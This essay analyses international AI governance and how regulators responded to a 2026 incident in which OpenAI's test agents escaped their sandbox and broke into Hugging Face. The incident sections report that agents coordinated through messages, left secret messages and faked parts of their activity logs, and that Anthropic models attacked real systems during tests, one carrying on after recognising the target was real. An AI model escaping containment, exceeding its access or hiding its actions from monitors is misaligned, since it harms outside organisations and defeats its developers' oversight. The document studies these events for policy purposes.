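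The panel's report states that its members had full discretion over the content, so governments do not seem to have edited it. Giving them this discretion was probably the right choice for a subject that changes every few months. But governments still have some influence, because the Assembly appoints the members and can decide in 2027 whether the panel continues.

The panel is less clearly independent of the AI industry. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. It also provides for the UN to support the panel "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, so the panel depends on donors. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026)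 names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and criticizes the panel for not disclosing how much each gave or on what conditions. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed companies it assesses.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. It would also be hard to find a panel of AI experts with no such links. The website that published their criticism has also received Omidyar money. Publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does, would take little effort and let readers judge for themselves.

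### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The report's central finding is that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Collingridge described much the same problem in 1980. The panel adds reasons why evidence on AI is slow to arrive.

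Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Models can also memorise the answers to public tests, and some can recognise when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, researchers have seen models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. The panel concludes that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

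The report also shows how few organisations make these decisions. Of 107 notable models in 2025, American institutions produced 59, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Companies produced 91% of the total. 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions about governing AI.

A panel drawn from every region may be better at noticing problems outside rich countries. One example in the report is Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned a sentence telling a patient they had received intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. A hospital relying on an English-language safety test would have no warning of such errors.

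The report leaves several questions unsettled, including how AI affects employment. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel's members could not say how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic. They counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to codes of ethics, but found little evidence about which ones work.

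Tucker and colleagues make two good criticisms of the report. It warns against relying on companies' own tests, yet it uses benchmark scores and other evidence from developers or groups close to them without explaining how it corrected for that. It also presents a "broad consensus" of 40 people from very different fields, although the panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreements. A government reading it can't tell whether nearly every member accepted a finding or a third of them disputed it.

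Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be about three to eight times longer after a year. The panel can issue shorter briefs between annual reports, and published one in September 2026. Its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue in May 2027.

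### Two reports with the same chair

The panel's work overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chairs. The report is part of a series that the countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from representatives of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The experts too had full discretion over the content. The safety report concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also has to cover AI's benefits and its effects on farming, schools, jobs and culture.

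There is a reasonable case for keeping both the UN panel and the safety report. In 2024 Carnegie Endowment researchers argued that the risks of advanced AI needed a separate assessment that could be faster and more technically detailed than a UN process. They warned that giving one organisation both jobs could slow the specialised report and compromise its independence. The UN panel has since been faster than they might have expected. Unlike the safety report, it was appointed by the General Assembly, so a government with no AI industry has more reason to regard the panel's findings as its own.

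The two reports draw on much of the same research and share a chair, though, so their agreement does not count as two independent confirmations. Tucker and colleagues also think the UN report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of the panel's most prominent members.

### What governments did in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN's *FAQ* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries. The Dialogue is not a negotiation, and each session ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, who in Geneva were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw agreement emerging on four points: AI holds great promise if countries weigh it against the risks; large gaps in computing power and skills persist; human rights, and especially children, need protection; and no government or company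 can govern AI alone.

Few would disagree with these points, and they aren't binding. The written submissions before the meeting show more about what governments want. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A government with few data centres has good reason to worry more about missing out on AI than about a developer in California losing control of a model, but with these priorities, governments are unlikely to agree on strict rules for frontier developers at the Dialogue.

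At the meeting, Guterres announced a pledge on children's safety and a network for sharing expertise, and pressed for a global fund for AI. According to a UN transcript, the chair of one session said he had also called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. These measures would be much closer to oversight, but the co-chairs' four points don't include them.

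The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a UN review of digital policy in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The General Assembly may decide during that review whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. The same article quotes the first co-chairs as admitting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

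Including everyone gives the Dialogue its authority and also makes agreement difficult. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that countries may agree only on the minimum that all of them accept. Countries did not have to resolve their disagreements in Geneva, because the co-chairs could leave these out of their summary.

### What the Council of Europe's treaty requires

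The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and several helped to negotiate it. The convention creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, unlike the Dialogue's summaries. These states must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have a way of assessing and reducing risks to all three. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each party must have at least one independent domestic body to oversee compliance, with enough powers, expertise and money to do so.

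The treaty is most concrete about remedies. If an AI system could significantly affect someone's human rights, the authorities must keep records about it and give affected people enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". That phrase could cover cases like the Dutch childcare scandal, where the European rules on automated decisions did not help parents with high risk scores because an official had the final say.

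The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the main obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. Suppose two countries join and Calder, the imaginary American developer, sells its model in both. One could subject Calder to binding rules on transparency and risk, while the other could publish guidance for companies and claim that this was appropriate. The second country would still have to pursue the convention's aims, but the convention sets no minimum that Calder itself would have to meet.

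States can also leave out activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence. It exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. An experiment like the British institute's in July 2026, when models acted against real people on the open internet, might therefore not have been exempt as research. A government could still argue that such a test concerned national security.

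The parties monitor one another through a conference of their representatives. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in both public bodies and companies. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and can't fine a state. The convention also doesn't let individuals complain to an international court. If a government violates someone's rights by using AI, that person can still go to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the national courts, but only under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

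Signatories express an intention to join the treaty, but their duties begin only after ratification. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. Ten signed on the first day, including the EU, Britain, Israel and the United States. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in the first half of 2025, but by the middle of that year none had ratified it. Later ratifications may have changed the treaty's status, and the Council of Europe's treaty office publishes a current list of ratifications.

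The convention would probably have the least effect in the EU, where the AI Act already sets more detailed rules. It could matter more in a country that has no AI law but has courts willing to apply a treaty. It could also help protect oversight after a change of government, because ministers find it harder to abolish an independent overseer that a treaty requires.

### Companies that report on themselves

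The G7 addressed companies more directly in 2023, during Japan's presidency, when it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework where companies describe how they follow the code. Its questions cover seven areas, including how a company identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content.

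The first round, published that spring, included answers from twenty organisations. Among them were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers were missing. Some of the organisations mainly build on or sell other companies' models, so the list is a poor guide to who makes frontier AI.

The answers are hard to compare because most are free text. Asked how it tests for dangerous abilities, Calder could write that it "conducts extensive red-teaming", meaning that testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. A competitor could write the same sentence, even though one company might have given 30 specialists three months and the other two employees a week. The questions also cover a company's general practices, so even a careful answer may not show what the company did before releasing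 a particular model. The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true.

The framework still has some value. It gives buyers and journalists one place to look, and a company that describes a safety practice publicly may find it embarrassing to drop it. Companies from countries with no AI law can take part. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report that the new version uses additional sources of data. But when G7 leaders met with AI executives the next month, their statements did not mention the Hiroshima process. Adding a few numerical questions, such as how many days outside testers had with each new model, would make companies' answers much easier to compare.

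### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration objects to global oversight in principle. Its representative at the UN said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. The representative also complained that the selection of the panel was not transparent. In Geneva, a White House adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention under President Biden, but ratification looks unlikely while the administration holds this view.

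The United States prefers groups it leads. Its Pax Silica initiative, which began in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the export order against Anthropic has left many of them wanting reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Joining Pax Silica may help with that, but it won't give them information about whether the models are safe.

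China supports a large role for the UN and asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It is also setting up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described the launch as more about appearances than a clear commitment.

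China's position is more attractive to developing countries because it offers them training courses and computing centres, which they want, and because Chinese companies already give away capable open models. China also gives up little by taking this position. It can provide training and computing without requiring Chinese developers to let foreigners examine their unreleased models, and it can easily support the UN while the UN has no power to inspect anyone. Neither government has shown that it would accept outside inspection of its own companies, which an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would need.

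### Can shared evidence come before powers?

These bodies will disappoint anyone who wants a dangerous model stopped. Their defenders usually argue that governments won't agree on rules until they agree on the facts. The panel's co-chairs avoided making policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs presented their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere.

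Climate policy gives this defence some support. The IPCC, founded in 1988, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on the UN climate convention two years later. A panel without powers can evidently help bring about a treaty. But the next steps can be slow, since global emissions kept rising for decades after the convention.

AI also differs from the climate in a way that weakens the argument. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but nobody outside a frontier developer can test what its unreleased model can do unless the developer or a government provides access. The UN panel is only allowed to synthesise existing research, so it depends on what companies have published and what outside testers have found. For the most capable models, shared evidence can't all be gathered before any powers are granted, because somebody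 needs the power to obtain it.

The UN doesn't need to hold that power itself. The European Commission can demand documents and test models, and California receives reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. Both could remove trade secrets and dangerous details from their findings and pass the rest to the panel. The panel could then compare companies' claims with what regulators had seen, and countries with no leverage over AI companies would benefit from the EU's. Confidentiality rules would limit how much the Commission could share, but even a count of serious incidents by type would give the panel more information than it has now.

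Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to begin. The OECD (2026) told the Dialogue that its common framework promotes consistency in identifying and learning from AI harms. If the co-chairs of the second Dialogue got governments to agree to use one definition and send their records to one place, they would help fill a gap that Schwab and colleagues found in all twenty jurisdictions they studied. American and Chinese cooperation would make this much more useful. Experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models.

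## How overseers responded to the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that its own models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Governments learned most of what they know about these events from the companies, and then had to work out whether their rules covered an unreleased model.

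### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in the versions it sells. It had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, and combined their efforts by leaving one another messages. Nobody had told them to attack another company. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, but its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

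About 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and that it had found no sign of changes to its public models, according to Scientific American. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first announcement to say that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

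Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helps run its tests. The models attacked real organisations while looking for simulated targets. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to a break-in. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real.

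### Who learned what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission during training | One team inside OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage that agents had caused | The leaders of the response, who do not grasp that agents are messaging one another |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops the attack, and later the FBI |
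| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it makes the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI, which then tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |
| 24 July | Anthropic finds its three incidents in a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic, which starts telling the organisations on 27 July |
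| 30 July | Anthropic announces its incidents | The public |

OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI had heard about it before OpenAI did. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it publicly disclosed the attack within about a day. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a European Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before their announcements.

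The victims were an unreliable source of warnings. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, even though the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April. Those organisations might never have complained to anyone if Anthropic had not searched its own records.

Voluntary disclosure also left gaps. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI explained that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. This is true, but it justifies creating a standard more than it justifies withholding the information.

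The outside investigation had gaps too. OpenAI gave access to two AI research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the first warning in May and the days when OpenAI finally noticed. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore explain much less about the company than about the agents, whereas an aviation accident investigator would examine both.

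### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. It covers four kinds of event:

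1. **Access to a model's weights.** Someone obtains or changes the weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so this does not apply.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The harm has to come from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The known damage was far too small.
3. **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
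4. **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to produce the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth is a serious possibility, and every part of it has to be true. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed its restrictions, but perhaps they were simply using every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when METR reported, according to Mission Local, that the agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

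KQED writes that the law's exception for evaluations covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not whether models would slip past OpenAI's controls and attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the law's wording. Under the broader reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything by calling it a test.

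The hardest requirement to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think that an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the disasters the law was written to address. A reasonable counterargument is that the law's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents carried out such an attack against a well-defended company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". An official would still have to explain how a small breach made a catastrophe materially more likely.

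On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings, so some of the most relevant evidence was not yet public. The decision may still have been correct, but it illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that California needs to know whether a model deceived its developer before it can require the report that would help it find out.

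In the Anthropic incidents, the models attacked because their instructions told them to attack something and the internet connection was open. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test environment. A law that requires deception would not cover an accident like this, even if the victims suffered the same harm.

Requiring a report in July would not have helped much. OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to tell the state, two weeks after it told the public. According to Arnold and Llerena, the report would need little more than a date and a brief summary. A report about the first unauthorised internet access could have been far more useful. If OpenAI had recognised the importance of that access in late May, a 15-day deadline would have fallen in the first half of June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But no harm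 had yet occurred that would have triggered the law's reporting requirement.

### Attorneys general with older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation that does not depend on whether the Office of Emergency Services agrees the attack was reportable. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing a Politico report, says Bonta is watching whether the wider AI industry complies with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

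Bonta also has a binding agreement with OpenAI. In 2025 he was one of the officials who approved the company's restructuring, and in return it made security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. The agreement could be a better basis for an investigation than SB 53's reporting duty, because Bonta could ask what the committee knew about the May warning whether or not anyone was injured.

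Other states also relied on older powers. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. A subpoena can obtain much more than SB 53's short incident report. But an attorney general has to show that a company broke a law, and a consumer protection law may not apply to an attack in which the victim was another business.

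These offices also don't specialize in AI. The coalition's announcement, in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, describes the model as one OpenAI had "released" in July. By OpenAI's account, it was an internal prototype, which is why the reporting laws were so hard to apply to it.

### The EU and the research exemption

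The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Its definition, like California's, depends on actual harm, but sets a lower threshold. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and did no irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. The theft of credentials and internal data might count as damage to property, or as a violation of fundamental rights if it exposed people's personal information, but a regulator could reasonably decide that it was neither.

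The Commission did receive a formal report about the German website. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this on 8 September and said that the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). He spoke days after the press had revealed the takeover and more than three months after it happened.

After the two sets of break-ins, the European Commission began by talking to the companies and reviewing documents they supplied voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the requests were sent in October and that the Commission wanted more detail about the breaches,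 including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. The Commission also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and how well people can monitor advanced models.

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On the narrow reading of the Commission's powers, the exemption applies because both companies were testing, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be sold. Legislators wanted laboratories to be free to experiment, and regulators should want companies to test for dangerous abilities.

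On the broader reading, the companies already sell models that pose a systemic risk, and the Act requires such providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase presumably refers to planned trials and may not include an accidental escape.

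The exemption looks weakest for models that were already on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private data from Hugging Face to a public page. The Commission could argue that OpenAI was by then testing a model it had already released. It would have a harder time making that case about the research model, which led the attack and did more harm.

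If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the AI Office cannot act on the most capable models during the months when they have the fewest safeguards. If it covers very little, the office will have to supervise research inside laboratories with a safety unit of about 40 people. A sensible compromise would be to end the exemption when a test affects outsiders. Contained experiments would stay exempt, and developers would be responsible for keeping them contained.

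Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission says only that it is assessing their replies. The companies are likely to point out that the break-ins took place before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August.

### The FBI, Congress and the UN panel

The FBI was the first US federal body known to have heard about the attack. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. A criminal case would be difficult because US law criminalizes intentional computer break-ins, and no person appears to have intended this one. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

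Mission Local reported that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". No federal law required the company to report the incident to an AI regulator. An export order like the one against Anthropic in June would have little effect on a model without customers, beyond keeping the developer's foreign employees away from it. OpenAI itself deactivated the research model and paused some of its training.

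The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first short brief, published on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says three conditions for it came together at OpenAI: a goal the developer did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that made this possible.

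The panel's simpler explanation is that OpenAI neglected basic security and that safeguards are not keeping up with the models' abilities. Its more worrying explanation is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If that is right, better barriers will help for a while, but a more capable agent may understand them and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat uncertainty about the future as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

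OpenAI's findings support parts of both explanations. Its monitoring software was not running on these tests, and the company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI improved the software after it knew what to look for. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had increased during training, which had rewarded it. Some agents refused to join the attack, while others recognised that it was probably unauthorised and went ahead.

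The panel produced its brief two months after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast for a UN body. But it had no power to demand records, so it could not fill the gaps OpenAI had left in the outside investigation. The panel suggested that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security, which is plausible, since agents that one company was testing attacked another company and a German website. Governments would need reliable reports of such events, though, before they could do much about them together.

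### Reporting before someone gets hurt

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report an event to depend on what a government could learn from it. A developer would report an event if it caused harm, was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

A broad reporting rule could send officials far too many reports. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state did not design SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, so a rule covering every attempt would make the few important reports hard to find. A rule limited to unauthorised access to outside systems would be manageable. Anthropic found such access in six of the runs it reviewed, or about one in every 23,500, and those six runs amounted to three incidents.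 Companies could report less serious events in a regular summary, with their names removed if necessary.

Public records already show the disagreement over definitions. The OECD's automated incident monitor classified the attack as an AI incident because it had harmed property, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). California concluded that the same attack did not have to be reported to the state. The monitor's classification has no legal effect, but it shows how much the number of "incidents" depends on which body's definition is used.

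To report earlier, companies would also need to recognise warnings. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission in May, but the people who handled the outage in July did not know how important this was. A legal duty to report might have encouraged somebody to pass the information on. The duty would work better if it named specific events, such as a model reaching the internet despite its developer's efforts to prevent it, because a junior employee could then recognise them without judging whether a catastrophe had become more likely.

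### OpenAI's call for a stricter law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen their security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI had opposed the state's first attempt at such a law and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days before OpenAI's request.

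Some people suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warns in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself had argued a year earlier that large firms could absorb the cost of regulation but young companies often could not. OpenAI's request for more regulation may also have been good publicity, since it reminded people how powerful the company's unreleased models are.

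The suspicion is reasonable but a weak argument against the proposal. Reporting costs very little for a developer with nothing to report. Monitoring costs more because it takes computing power and skilled staff, but a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier model should usually be able to afford it. California could also phase in the monitoring duty for companies below the $500 million revenue threshold that SB 53 already uses. Kimura accepts that the rules could help OpenAI and still be necessary.

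A better criticism is that OpenAI's proposal defines a serious incident too narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover Anthropic's break-ins and the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the weeks when OpenAI's agents were getting around only OpenAI's own controls, which is when a warning would have helped most.

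### Powers to investigate and share

Even under a broader definition, companies would file short reports unless somebody could ask follow-up questions. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders needed to know about the attack, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how quickly the company had told the people affected. They want agencies to have the power to investigate and to update the rules as they learn which events matter. Companies will worry about trade secrets. Engineers should not have to write a long report while they are stopping an attack, so an agency could accept a brief notice at first and require the details later.

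Compulsory powers would also be fairer to companies that disclose incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs and now face questions from the Commission, while a developer that searched its records and said nothing might face none. A company could also avoid finding incidents by not looking, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for the risk assessments that are supposed to reveal them.

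Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. A good auditor might well have asked why OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its most dangerous tests. But in July, OpenAI rebuilt part of its test system and resumed testing within days, so a yearly audit could easily have missed the problem.

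Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to share what they learn. Some state laws restrict this, so a report about a company's internal models could stay in an Illinois office with nobody qualified to assess it. The AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Developers may fear leaks, and a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. These are good reasons to limit which details an agency shares and with whom, but weaker reasons to withhold a warning from a company that uses the same vulnerable software, as OpenAI accepted when it told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had found.
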